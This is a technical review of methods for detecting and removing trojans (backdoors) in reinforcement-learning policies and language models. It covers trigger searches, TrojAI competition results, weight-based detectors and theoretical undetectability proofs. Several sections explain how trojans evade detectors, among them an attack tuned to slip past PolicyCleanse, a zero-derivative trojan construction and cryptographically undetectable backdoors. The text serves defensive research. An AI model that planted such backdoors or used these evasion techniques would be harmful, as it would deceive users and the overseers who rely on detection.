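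A move's score depends on its most damaging continuation, not the average over all its continuations. This suits a search for triggers, because a move that begins the trigger sequence may be harmless in almost every other continuation.

The researchers trained ten trojaned policies for each environment and compared Plan2Cleanse with PolicyCleanse and random moves. Besides the race between ants or humanoids, they used a simulated mobile network, where the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious device. The trojans in the mobile network differed in how often the trigger activated them. The table shows the share of 500 seeds for which a search of up to 1,000 episodes found a working trigger.

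| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

For ants, random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so these trojans must respond to many sequences of moves besides the attacker's. Random moves almost never worked for humanoids, so that result is better evidence that a guided search helps.

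Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 environment steps per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For ants, the figures were 384 and 1,296. Finding the first trigger may take more steps than these averages, because once the search has found one trigger, it can quickly find similar ones nearby. The success rate stayed close to 100% when the only rewards were 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and random noise in the rewards made little difference. The search found no triggers in clean policies.

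Once the search has mapped the dangerous moves, the defender can watch for them during operation and use a second tree search to choose a safer response. This raised the humanoids' win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, but each replacement action took about 2,000 simulated steps. For ants, the win rate reached 31.3%, below the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining the policy.

### Using the policy's own value estimates

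When the trigger is a patch of pixels, the search has to cover changes to the observation instead of an opponent's moves. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, use the critic to guide it. Because the attacker altered the rewards, the critic learned to expect a high reward when the trigger was present. BIRD looks for the change Δ that raises this expectation the most:

max over Δ of E[ Σₐ π(*a*|*x* + Δ) *Q*(*x* + Δ, *a*) ]

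*Q* is the estimated value of taking action *a*, and the average is over observations *x* from the clean environment. Penalties favour changes that affect few pixels and form a compact patch.

The defender then adds Δ to every observation and measures the return the policy actually collects. In a trojaned policy, the expected reward rises while the actual reward collapses. In a clean policy, a change that raises the expected reward should improve the policy's play or make no difference. The detection score is

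φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / (largest possible difference in return)

and BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. If the largest possible difference is 1,000 points and Δ reduces the return from 950 to 20, φ is −0.93 and BIRD flags the policy. A fall to 200 would give −0.75, which is not enough. The threshold therefore works only for policies that normally perform close to the maximum. If returns range from 0 to 1,000, a policy that normally earns 800 cannot score below −0.8, even if the trigger makes it lose everything.

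Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in Atari games, cooperative tasks and competitive tasks, with five trojaned and five clean policies in each of nine settings. The F1 score was 1.00 for cooperative agents trained with COMA, 0.909 for the Atari game Qbert and 0.667 for You Shall Not Pass. A score of 0.909 means that BIRD caught all five trojaned policies and flagged one clean one. BIRD would score 0.667 if it flagged all ten policies, caught three trojaned ones with one false alarm, or caught four with three false alarms.

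In Space Invaders, the F1 score ranged from 0.833 to 1.00 as the researchers changed the trigger's shape, size and frequency. They tested the same five clean policies each time, but judging by the scores, the number of false alarms among them varied from zero to two. The outcome of the search therefore probably depends partly on chance.

Measuring the return still worked much better than the usual test for image classifiers, which treats an unusually small reconstructed trigger as the sign of a trojan. With that test, the F1 scores fell to 0.347 for COMA, 0.571 for Qbert and 0.263 for You Shall Not Pass.

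### Reconstructing the trigger after an attack

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from runs in which the trigger has already harmed the policy's performance. It assumes that the attacker can access the environment where the policy operates and that the defender has no clean copy of that environment.

SHINE first fits a statistical model that predicts the total reward of each run from what happened at each time step. The steps that contribute most to the failures are most likely to contain the trigger. SHINE then looks for the smallest part of the observations at those steps that still produces the same actions when everything else is set to zero. It uses the average content of that part as the reconstructed trigger. This method examines the trigger while it is influencing the policy, unlike attribution on trigger-free observations.

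The reconstructed triggers closely matched the real ones, with F1 scores between 0.930 and 0.998 across seven settings. In Pong, the score was still 0.978 with only 20 failed runs. These scores measure reconstruction accuracy, not detection rate, because SHINE does not determine whether a policy is trojaned. The researchers recommend applying its retraining step to any policy, clean or not.

The evidence on how well SHINE works is mixed. *Plan2Cleanse* could not reproduce the reported improvements in Atari games, even with the official code and correspondence with SHINE's first author, but Yu and colleagues found that SHINE fully restored performance against ordinary attacks.

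Plan2Cleanse also has an Atari version that needs frames containing the trigger. It divides each frame into 49 cells and fills in one cell at a time from the surrounding pixels. If only one of the 49 cells changes the policy's action when filled in, that cell gets a vote. Across 1,000 frames, the trigger's cell received between 70% and 94% of the votes for four patch shapes. In a clean policy that saw the same kind of patch, the leading cell received half of the 18 votes. One of the trojaned policies produced only 15 votes, so the verdict can depend on very few frames.

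### Access and cost

The requirements of the four methods differ more than their common aim suggests.

| Method | What the defender needs | Reported cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Control of the opponent; the policy's rewards | About 6 hours for 2,500 training rounds |
| Plan2Cleanse | The same, with a simulator that can try many continuations from one state | 46 steps per trigger (humanoids), 384 (ants) |
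| BIRD | The policy network, the value network and a clean environment | 12 minutes |
| SHINE | The policy network and failed runs that contain the trigger | 4.8 to 12 hours |

Yu and colleagues measured the time for BIRD and the shorter time for SHINE by running both methods on Atari games with the same hardware. Retraining the policy to remove the trojan took another 1.1 hours with BIRD and almost 2 hours with SHINE.

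BIRD is the fastest of the three methods with reported times, but it relies on the value network, which the supplier can easily tamper with. An attacker could attach a clean policy's value network, which would not predict a high reward when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and discuss how to extend BIRD to handle it.

### Replaying a recovered trigger

A recovered trigger is better evidence than an anomalous drift score because anybody can replay it. Suppose a sequence of moves makes a humanoid fall in 95 of 100 new runs, while ordinary moves make it fall in 5. The supplier can repeat the test, and the result does not depend on a classifier trained on other policies. Using new runs also helps rule out false triggers, since a search through thousands of candidates will probably turn up a few bad outcomes by chance.

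A thorough search can find weaknesses even in an untampered policy, so a reproducible failure does not prove that somebody planted a trojan. BIRD's false alarms may have come from such weaknesses. Replaying the same input against a clean policy for the same task would help to distinguish a trojan from an ordinary weakness.

The recovered trigger may also differ from the attacker's. *Plan2Cleanse* measured the distance between sequences of moves and found that recovered triggers were closer to the real trigger than ordinary play was, but still quite different from it. Their average distance from the real trigger was 2.5 for humanoids and 1.9 for ants, compared with 3.7 and 2.4 for ordinary play.

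This matters mainly for repair, because any sequence that sets off the trojan is enough to expose it. When Chen and colleagues retrained COMA agents to resist only the recovered trigger, the agents won 6.7% of games in which the real trigger appeared. The win rate rose to 90.7% when the researchers also reset the neurons that the recovered trigger activated most strongly, because the real trigger relied on many of the same neurons.

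### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a policy is clean, because the trigger may lie outside the space searched. BIRD's penalties discourage changes as widespread as the LavaWorld trigger, and SHINE's filter for pixel triggers discards any candidate that covers more than about 5% of the observation, or seven of the 147 numbers in LavaWorld. A cross of lava squares poses a different problem, because its position in the policy's view changes as the agent moves. BIRD can in principle let Δ vary with the observation, but it was tested on attacks that used patches in a fixed place.

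Searches over an opponent's moves are also limited because each starts from a particular state and covers only a certain number of steps, 10 for humanoids and up to 60 for ants. The defender can repeat the search from other states with more computation, but no number of repetitions guarantees finding a rare trigger.

The reward must also reveal the harm soon enough. Guo and colleagues designed an attack to evade their own detector, PolicyCleanse, by making the policy fail more slowly. The attacker repeatedly adjusts how badly the losing policy performs and runs PolicyCleanse on the result, until the trojan does as much damage as it can without being detected. After 10 to 13 rounds, this attack escaped detection in all four games, but it became at least 19.6% less effective, and failure took between 14% and 59% more steps. In three of the games, the trojaned agents failed little more often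 than clean ones. The attacker may give up less in tasks where slow damage is still serious.

Some harm does not affect the reward. A trojaned delivery robot could carry certain parcels past an accomplice and still arrive on time. If the reward measures only delivery times, a search for the largest loss of reward will not find this behaviour. Yuan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it greatly reduces the return, so their definition excludes such cases. Plan2Cleanse lets the defender search for a specific event instead, such as a fall or a lost connection, but the defender must then guess what the attacker wants.

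Yu and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE against trojans that are harder to find through rewards. The table shows the share of lost performance that each method recovered.

| Type of attack | BIRD | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Limited changes to the rewards during training | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Patch that moves around the corners of the screen | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Sequences of actions by cooperating agents | 0.82 | 0.84 |

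Both methods did worst against the trojans planted with limited reward changes. For BIRD, this is probably because an attacker who cannot offer unusually high rewards does not train the critic to predict such rewards, so its value estimates no longer help locate the trigger. The reason is less clear for SHINE, which does not use value estimates.

These figures measure performance after retraining, not how often trojans are detected. Retraining can help even if the defender never finds the trigger. Against ordinary attacks, retraining without any search recovered 0.67 of the lost performance in Breakout and all of it in Space Invaders, but only 0.06 in Pong. The figures also don't apply to trojans that leave the return unchanged, since there is no lost performance to recover. The limited-reward trojans did lower the return once the trigger appeared, so a defender who found the trigger could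 still have confirmed it by replaying it.

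## How accuracy holds up across environments

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested a detector on policies they had trained or chosen themselves. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the policies, research teams built the detectors, and NIST ran the detectors on policies that the teams had never seen. After LavaWorld, the programme repeated the test in three more environments.

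### How the hidden tests worked

The evaluators divided the policies for each environment into three sets. They gave the teams a labelled training set, kept a test set on a NIST server for scoring, and withheld a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. A team could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, so it might improve its test score by trial and error without seeing the test policies.

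Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST's server ran on a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector had to output the probability that each test policy was trojaned. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams could have examined the test policies by hand if they had received them, and the programme's goal was to develop detectors that worked automatically.

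The evaluators checked for overfitting in one of the image classification rounds. Detectors often did better on the training networks than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Repeated submissions therefore seem to have done little to inflate that round's test scores.

NIST has since published the Colorful Memory test policies. Developers can now tune detectors on them, so a high score there is weaker evidence of a detector's accuracy than it was during the programme.

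### The three later environments

The table summarises the trojans and networks in the three environments.

| Environment | Trigger | Trojaned behaviour | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | A cross of five lava squares | Enter one of those squares | Small convolutional or fully connected network without memory |
| Colorful Memory | Colours of nine squares at the end of a corridor, three squares in the starting room, or both | Go to the wrong object | Convolutional network with two memory layers |
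| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Moving obstacles that hold set positions around the robot | Drive to the hazard instead of the goal | Small network in two depths and two widths, with continuous outputs |

Randomized LavaWorld was harder to learn than LavaWorld. Ashcraft and colleagues started each policy on a 7x7 grid with five lava squares and no trigger. Once its average reward reached 0.8, they moved it to an 11x11 grid with ten lava squares and introduced the trojan. Most training runs still failed to meet their performance threshold. The trojaned policies they kept succeeded at the attacker's task 93% of the time.

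In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room that contains either a ball or a key. It then walks down a corridor to a T-junction with a ball on one side and a key on the other, and must go to the object that matches the one in the room. The policy cannot see both ends of the corridor at once, so it has to remember the first object. It also has to remember the trigger, which is out of view by the time the agent reaches either object.

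The memory comes from gated recurrent units, layers that carry a list of numbers from each time step to the next. The larger version of the network has 256 of these numbers per layer, and the smaller has 64. Training took hundreds of millions of observations, compared with at most 5 million for LavaWorld.

At first, the trojaned policies often chose the wrong object when the wall colours merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these mistakes by changing the wall colours in four of the eight trigger-free copies of the training environment. The new colours differed from the trigger in only a few squares, but the ordinary rewards still applied.

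Modified Safety Gymnasium is a physics simulation in which a robot with two independently driven wheels has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while teal blocks wander around it. The robot's sensor measures the direction and distance of each kind of object. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the green circle and loses some for moving closer to the red circle when it is less than one unit away. For example, moving 0.1 units closer to the green circle earns 0.1, and moving the same amount closer to the red circle from 0.5 units away loses 0.025. During training, the reward reversed whenever the blocks were in the trigger formation, such as one on each side of the robot, so the robot learned to pursue the red circle when they were in that formation.

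### Average scores and the entry threshold

The next table gives average scores for the detectors that the evaluators chose for detailed analysis. The last column is the average for the main team from SRI International, the research institute where Acharya and colleagues developed the Jacobian method with university researchers.

| Environment | Detectors | Policies | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean cross-entropy | SRI team's ROC-AUC |
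|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 19 | 296 | 0.989 | 0.300 | 0.979 |
| Colorful Memory | 17 | 48 | 0.947 | 0.391 | 0.955 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 8 | 80 | 0.950 | 0.294 | 0.960 |

These averages include only detectors that had a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an ROC-AUC of about 0.85 or more, and that analysed more than half of the policies. They therefore overstate how well a typical detector performs. The evaluators also selected the detectors using the same scores they then averaged, which favours detectors that were lucky on the test set. Still, at least four teams qualified in every environment, so success did not depend on one exceptional entry.

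The averages count each submission separately, which gives more weight to teams that submitted often. In Safety Gymnasium, one team submitted five of the eight detectors, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.932. Giving each team equal weight changes the averages to 0.983 for Randomized LavaWorld, 0.955 for Colorful Memory and 0.969 for Safety Gymnasium.

The differences between environments are also uncertain because there were few policies. If half of the 48 Colorful Memory policies were trojaned, an ROC-AUC of 0.947 for one detector would have a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over 17 detectors reduces this error only slightly, because they all classified the same 48 policies. The results are compatible with either a modest decline or almost no decline after Randomized LavaWorld.

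A high ROC-AUC did not guarantee useful probabilities. In Randomized LavaWorld, two teams each had an average ROC-AUC of 0.999, meaning they ranked the policies almost perfectly, but one had a cross-entropy of 0.128 and the other 0.448. A buyer checking a single policy has nothing to rank it against, so the team with the lower cross-entropy would be the better choice.

The published results list teams, not techniques, so SRI's scores may not measure the Jacobian method. SRI also entered other detectors, including one that used only the policy's weights and scored 0.98 on LavaWorld. SRI's four entries on Randomized LavaWorld averaged 0.979, close to the 0.98 reported for the Jacobian method, so some of them probably used it. SRI had one qualifying entry in each of the other two environments, and neither matches a published Jacobian result. Those two scores are therefore weak evidence that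 the Jacobian method works for policies with memory or continuous actions.

### Which policies were harder to classify

The evaluators also studied which properties of a policy made detectors fail. For each detector, they trained a decision tree (a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests) to predict the detector's results from properties such as the policy's reward and network size. They calculated how much each property affected the tree's output.

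The trees reproduced the detectors' results poorly for Randomized LavaWorld, with an F1 score of 53%, so the evaluators drew no conclusions. The F1 scores were 97% for Colorful Memory and 100% for Safety Gymnasium. The evaluators did not limit the depth of the trees, so these high scores may partly reflect memorisation of a small number of policies.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts for several groups of policies.

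| Environment | Easier group | Correct verdicts | Harder group | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful Memory | Trigger-free reward below 0.915 (8 policies) | 94.9% ± 3.7 | Reward of 0.915 or more (40) | 85.4% ± 2.7 |
| Colorful Memory | Trigger pattern at the end of the corridor (32) | 91.9% ± 2.3 | No pattern there (16) | 77.2% ± 5.0 |
| Colorful Memory | Larger critic (24) | 92.4% ± 2.6 | Smaller critic (24) | 81.6% ± 3.8 |
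| Safety Gymnasium | Shallower network (40) | 94.7% ± 2.5 | Deeper network (40) | 84.4% ± 4.0 |
| Safety Gymnasium | Wider network (40) | 93.8% ± 2.7 | Narrower network (40) | 85.3% ± 3.9 |
| Safety Gymnasium | Second obstacle's offset below 201 (46) | 95.1% ± 2.2 | Offset of 201 or more (34) | 82.0% ± 4.6 |

The margins of error are too narrow. They match 95% confidence intervals that treat every verdict as independent, but the 17 Colorful Memory detectors all judged the same policies. The 272 verdicts on policies without a pattern at the end of the corridor cover only 16 policies. In the extreme case where all the detectors failed on the same policies, the margin for this group would be about 21 percentage points instead of 5.

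Detectors sometimes failed on the same policy. For example, 12 of the 17 misclassified one Colorful Memory policy. The evaluators list this policy's colour pattern among the properties that affected accuracy, but each pattern had only one policy, so something else unusual about this policy could have caused the errors.

#### Reward

Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse on Colorful Memory policies with a higher reward, which are the ones buyers would naturally choose. The comparison probably mixes the effect of reward with the difference between clean and trojaned policies. In the set that Ashcraft and colleagues describe, clean policies had an average trigger-free reward of 0.91 with the smaller network and 0.93 with the larger one, while trojaned policies averaged 0.97 with both. If the test policies were similar, most or all of the eight policies below 0.915 were clean.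 The comparison would then mainly show that detectors rarely raised a false alarm on those eight.

A similar problem affects the evaluators' finding that detectors did worse when the attack was more successful. Detectors were 84.6% accurate on the 24 policies that always responded to the trigger as the attacker wanted, and 89.5% accurate on the 24 that did not. But Ashcraft and colleagues kept only trojaned policies that always responded this way, and their clean policies almost never did. The two groups are therefore probably the trojaned and clean halves of the test set. If so, the detectors missed about 15% of trojaned policies and raised false alarms on about 11% of clean ones.

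In Safety Gymnasium, accuracy was 93.9% for policies with a success rate below 98.5% in the first of two test environments, and 84.5% for the rest. This comparison could have the same problem, because the analysis does not separate clean policies from trojaned ones.

#### Trigger and architecture

Trigger location had the clearest effect in Colorful Memory. The 16 policies without a pattern at the end of the corridor made up a third of the test set but accounted for 62 of the 106 wrong verdicts. Their only trigger pattern was probably in the starting room, because Ashcraft and colleagues assigned that type to a third of their policies. A room trigger uses three squares instead of nine, and the policy has to keep it in memory all the way down the corridor. Either difference might make the trojan harder to detect, and the results do not show which one does.

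The evaluators found that critic size affected accuracy but actor size did not. This distinction is doubtful because, in the networks Ashcraft and colleagues describe, a smaller critic always comes with a smaller actor and smaller memory layers. The decision trees could use any of these to identify the smaller network, so the result is not evidence about the critic in particular.

A network's size alone does not predict how difficult detection will be. Researchers who analyse weights generally expect a larger network to have more spare capacity in which to hide a trojan, but in Colorful Memory the smaller network was harder to classify. In Safety Gymnasium, deeper networks were harder to classify and wider ones were easier, although both changes make a network larger.

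The obstacle's position also affected detection accuracy in Safety Gymnasium. The offset appears to be the angle the second obstacle keeps relative to the robot. The evaluators had too few policies to draw conclusions about the first obstacle's position or the number of obstacles, so it is unclear why some formations would be harder to detect.

### Detecting trojans from the weights alone

Some teams classified policies without running them. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a simple linear formula could separate the weights of clean and trojaned networks. Their detector writes out all of a network's weights θₖ as one long list and calculates

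*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σₖ *c*ₖθₖ + *b*)))

where *p* is the probability that the network is trojaned. Training on labelled networks sets the coefficients *c*ₖ and the constant *b*.

Each network has far more weights than there are networks to learn from, so the detector first discards most of the weights. It calculates an ROC-AUC for each weight and keeps the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUCs are furthest from 0.5. A weight with an ROC-AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because its value is reliably lower in trojaned networks rather than higher. In the standard version, the detector also rescales each layer's weights and selects the 25 most informative groups of weights before choosing individual ones.

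Comparing the weights of different networks is difficult because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves their weights to different places in the list but does not change what the network does. The 500th weight in one network may therefore not correspond to the 500th in another. Huster and colleagues tried sorting the weights within each group, so that 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 become −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Sorting loses track of which neurons each weight connects but makes the lists comparable. For classifiers of handwritten digits trained from random starting weights, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

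The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), another TrojAI team, instead used summary statistics of the weights, such as the mean, the standard deviation and measures of matrix structure. The table compares these detectors with the Jacobian method.

| Detector | What it examines | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Jacobians and entropy | 0.99 | 0.98 |
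| Huster and colleagues | Individual weights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| ICSI | Statistics of the weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |

On LavaWorld, examining the weights was as accurate as examining how the policy responds to observations. It was also fast, with ICSI's detector processing the whole test in 616 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds per policy if it covered all 238 policies. On Randomized LavaWorld, the Jacobian method did better than both weight-based detectors. The best competing entry that Huster and colleagues list for that environment had an ROC-AUC of 1.00, but they do not say how it worked.

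The linear detector ranked policies much better than it estimated their probability of being trojaned. On Randomized LavaWorld, its ROC-AUC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than giving every policy a 50% probability.

The linear detector's perfect score on LavaWorld without sorting is surprising because Huster and colleagues state that the reinforcement learning policies started from random weights, like the digit classifiers on which the unsorted version failed. On Randomized LavaWorld, sorting slightly lowered the ROC-AUC, from 0.89 to 0.87. Sorting may be unnecessary here because some weights have the same meaning in every policy. For example, the last layer has a constant for each action and one for the value estimate, and these stay in the same place however the hidden neurons are arranged. If trojan training shifts such constants consistently, a linear formula can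 detect the change without sorting.

### Trojan behaviour or traces of training?

Weight-based detectors may be recognising the trojan itself, since the weights determine everything a policy does, including its response to the trigger. But the evaluators trained clean and trojaned policies differently, and any consistent difference in the weights would help a detector, even if that difference had nothing to do with the attack.

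Colorful Memory is the clearest example of such a difference. The clean and trojaned policies that Ashcraft and colleagues describe all chose the correct object in every trigger-free episode, but the clean policies had average rewards of 0.91 to 0.93 and the trojaned ones 0.97. If the reward declines with time as it does in LavaWorld, 0.97 means finishing after about 3% of the allowed steps, and 0.91 means finishing after 10%. The trojaned policies therefore seem to have been two or three times as fast, and a tester might have identified many of them by counting steps alone. It is unclear how well this would have worked, because the published averages do not show how much individual policies overlapped.

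A trojaned policy need not be faster than a clean one in ordinary episodes. The extra speed may come from longer training, which trojaned policies probably needed because they had two tasks to learn. Training with walls that resembled the trigger may also have changed how they behaved without it. A real attacker could give a policy the same trojan but train it until it matched the speed of a typical clean one, or slow it down. A detector that relied on the difference in speed would then fail.

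How the policies were selected may also provide clues. For Colorful Memory, the evaluators released 144 policies and set aside another 396 that either failed their accuracy criteria or were left over, so most policies never appeared in a test. If the evaluators had to choose more strictly among trojaned policies than among clean ones, the released trojaned and clean policies could differ in ways that randomly chosen ones would not.

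Such differences could also help the Jacobian method, because longer training can change a policy's derivatives as well as its weights.

Huster and colleagues tested whether their detector depends on the particular trigger. They trained 400 clothing-image classifiers with two different triggers, fitted the detector to clean networks and those with one trigger, and tested it on clean networks and those with the other. With sorting, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the detector had learned something common to both kinds of trojan. That could still be a trace of training with any trigger, because the researchers produced all the networks themselves.

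A more demanding test would use policies trained differently from those in the detector's training set. Some clean policies in the test set would train for longer than the trojaned ones, and both groups would have the same range of trigger-free rewards. If accuracy stayed near 0.95, speed or training time would be a much less plausible explanation.

One TrojAI round for networks that locate objects in images changed both the kinds of networks and the triggers between training and testing. The linear detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.52, about as good as guessing. Only one technique, which reconstructed the trigger, scored above 0.8.

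### Retraining and transfer

Developers can retrain a detector on new reference policies for each environment, which tests whether the method is adaptable. They can also apply a detector trained in one environment to another without retraining, which tests whether trojans leave the same signature in both.

Most of the TrojAI results show only that detectors can be adapted to each environment. The teams eventually had 222 labelled training policies for Randomized LavaWorld, 48 for Colorful Memory and 80 for Safety Gymnasium. The programme also required official entries to include a procedure for retraining on a new set of similar networks. A team could therefore qualify in all three environments with three separately trained detectors, or even three unrelated methods.

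Accuracy depends on the number of reference policies. Huster and colleagues found that their detector generally needed about 50 training networks for each architecture. In a language-processing round with only about 23 networks for each combination of task and architecture, many of their classifiers performed poorly. After they added the test networks to the training data, the average ROC-AUC on the holdout set was 0.77.

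The Jacobian method's result on Randomized LavaWorld is the main evidence of transfer for policies, because the researchers obtained it without any tuning. Reese and colleagues label the result "rev1". According to Majurski, the leaderboard recorded which release of training data was available for each submission, so the label may refer to the first release, which had a single example policy. If it does, the researchers could not have retrained their classifier on the evaluators' policies for the new environment. However, the two environments are very similar, so this is a limited test of transfer.

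For image classifiers, the evaluators tested transfer by running detectors from each of three rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detector did well in the third round but poorly on networks from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of networks with each round, which suggests that exposure to more varied examples helped. The programme concluded that a technique for one type of AI often fails for another, and that adapting it takes a lot of work.

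Run-time detectors for robot policies can fail in the same way. One signal tested in *TMT* detected nearly all GoBA attacks on familiar tasks but almost none on new ones.

### Language models

TrojAI also tested detectors on large language models, which choose among many thousands of next words or word fragments instead of a few actions. These models had up to 9 billion weights, while a LavaWorld policy takes up about 0.3 megabytes.

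In the first of these rounds, the evaluators planted fixed phrases as triggers, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A trojaned model had seen this phrase so often in training that it would complete it when given the word "mercury". An SRI detector that searched for unusually well-memorised sequences had an ROC-AUC of 1.00, although the test set had only 12 models.

In the instruction-following round of October 2024, the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model's response to it varied. For example, a trojaned model might answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it. The teams had 11 models for training, and the test set had 136. Every detector had an ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Always answering 50% would have given a better cross-entropy.

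The two language-model rounds differed in several ways, so the change in the trojans may not explain the whole decline. But the perfect score in the earlier round clearly depended on a side effect of how the evaluators had planted the trigger. The high scores for small policies may be more robust, since several kinds of detector achieved them in several environments, but nobody has yet shown that they would stay high after a similar change in how the policies are trained.

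## What trigger-free observations can and cannot reveal

A defender who examines a policy before deployment usually has only trigger-free observations, so policy-level detection depends on the trojan detectably changing how the policy handles them. The trojans that researchers have tested often caused such changes, but there is no guarantee that others will.

### Why a trace is plausible

A trojaned network must meet two conflicting objectives with one set of weights. Yu and colleagues argue that this conflict inevitably leaves a trace, because the trigger will work reliably only if the policy's action probabilities also shift when the trigger is absent.

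The two objectives apply to different observations, so they conflict only to the extent that the network responds to triggered and trigger-free observations in the same way. A network that separates the two kinds of observation perfectly can fully satisfy both objectives. The trojaned policy in the two-input example does this, since its logits match the clean policy's whenever the trigger is absent. Yu and colleagues also write that a trojaned policy remains indistinguishable from a clean one on benign inputs, which cannot be exactly true if a shift is inevitable.

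The detectors' results fit the idea that a trojan leaves a trace. The Jacobian method of Acharya and colleagues and the detectors that read weights both separated LavaWorld policies almost perfectly without seeing the trigger, but they use more than the policy's outputs. Evidence for a trace in the outputs alone is weaker. BehaviorGuard's clearest tests compared triggered episodes with trigger-free ones, and the faster play of the trojaned Colorful Memory policies may come from longer training. None of these tests used trojans designed to evade the detector being tested.

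The argument also assumes that the attacker trained both behaviours together. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) studies trojans added to a policy that has already been trained. For a simple network with one hidden layer, it proves an upper limit on how much the added trojan changes the expected return when the trigger is absent.

### When the outputs are identical

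Suppose a clean policy and a trojaned one give identical outputs for every trigger-free observation. Any test that examines only those outputs must reach the same verdict on both. If the test or the policies involve chance, individual verdicts can vary, but the test is equally likely to call either policy trojaned. For such a pair, the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5.

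Recording more whole episodes without the trigger does not help the defender tell the two policies apart. Both policies start in the same situations and choose actions with the same probabilities, and the environment responds to them in the same way, so any given trigger-free episode is equally likely under either policy.

A similar limit applies when the outputs are almost identical and the defender sees only the chosen actions. If the probability of any action or group of actions differs by at most δ between the clean and trojaned policies at every step, the probability of any verdict after *n* steps differs by at most *n*δ. For example, if δ is one in a million and the defender watches 10,000 steps, the difference is at most one percentage point, so a test that flags the clean policy 5% of the time would flag the trojaned one at most 6% of the time.

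This limit does not apply to a defender who can read the exact probabilities, because one observation can expose a tiny difference. But the difference is useful only if the defender knows what a clean policy would have output, and clean policies also differ from one another.

### When derivatives help

Derivatives can escape this argument because they describe what the outputs would do just outside the set of trigger-free observations. In the two-input example, the term 8*T* has no effect when *T* is 0, but its derivative is 8. That works because the effect grows steadily from *T* = 0. Now replace 8*T* with a term that stays at zero until *T* passes 0.5:

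forward = 1 − 4*L* + 16·max(0, *T* − 0.5), turn = 2*L*

| *T* | 8*T* | Derivative of 8*T* | 16·max(0, *T* − 0.5) | Derivative of 16·max(0, *T* − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

With the trigger present, the new term still adds 8 to the forward logit, so the policy walks into lava 95% of the time. At *T* = 0, the derivative is zero, as in the clean policy. More trigger-free observations would not help, because *T* is 0 in all of them. Small experimental changes would not help either, since raising *T* to 0.4 does not change the logits. The defender would have to raise *T* above 0.5, which amounts to searching for the trigger.

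A single hidden neuron could produce this term, and its activation would also be zero on every trigger-free observation. The difference would be only in the weights, and the defender would still have to recognise it among all the others.

The example proves that a trojan can have a zero derivative, but trojans may not usually have one. Ordinary training tends to spread a response over many neurons, and the side effects probably made the LavaWorld trojans detectable.

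### Theoretical limits

A defender with a policy's weights has all the information about it, but extracting that information may take an impractical amount of computation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used cryptography to study this problem for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They call a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the trojaned classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

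Earlier work proved separate results for defenders who can only query the classifier and for those who have its weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a result for deeper networks that holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power.

| Result | What the defender has | Networks covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
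|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | Outputs for any inputs the defender chooses | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | All weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in graphs are infeasible |
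| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, restricted later layers and whole-number inputs | None |

The query-only result is stronger than the argument about identical outputs, because the defender may try any input, not just trigger-free ones. Without the attacker's secret key for producing triggers, no efficient search can find a trigger or any other input on which the trojaned classifier differs from the original. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this trojan from someone who reads the weights.

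A policy that chooses among a few actions has the same form as a classifier, since both score each option for a given input. The query-only result should therefore apply to a policy's individual decisions, although the proof is for classifiers. The results for defenders with full access are harder to apply because they require a layer of random weights that training does not change, and developers normally train every layer of a policy. Neither proof covers a network like those in LavaWorld.

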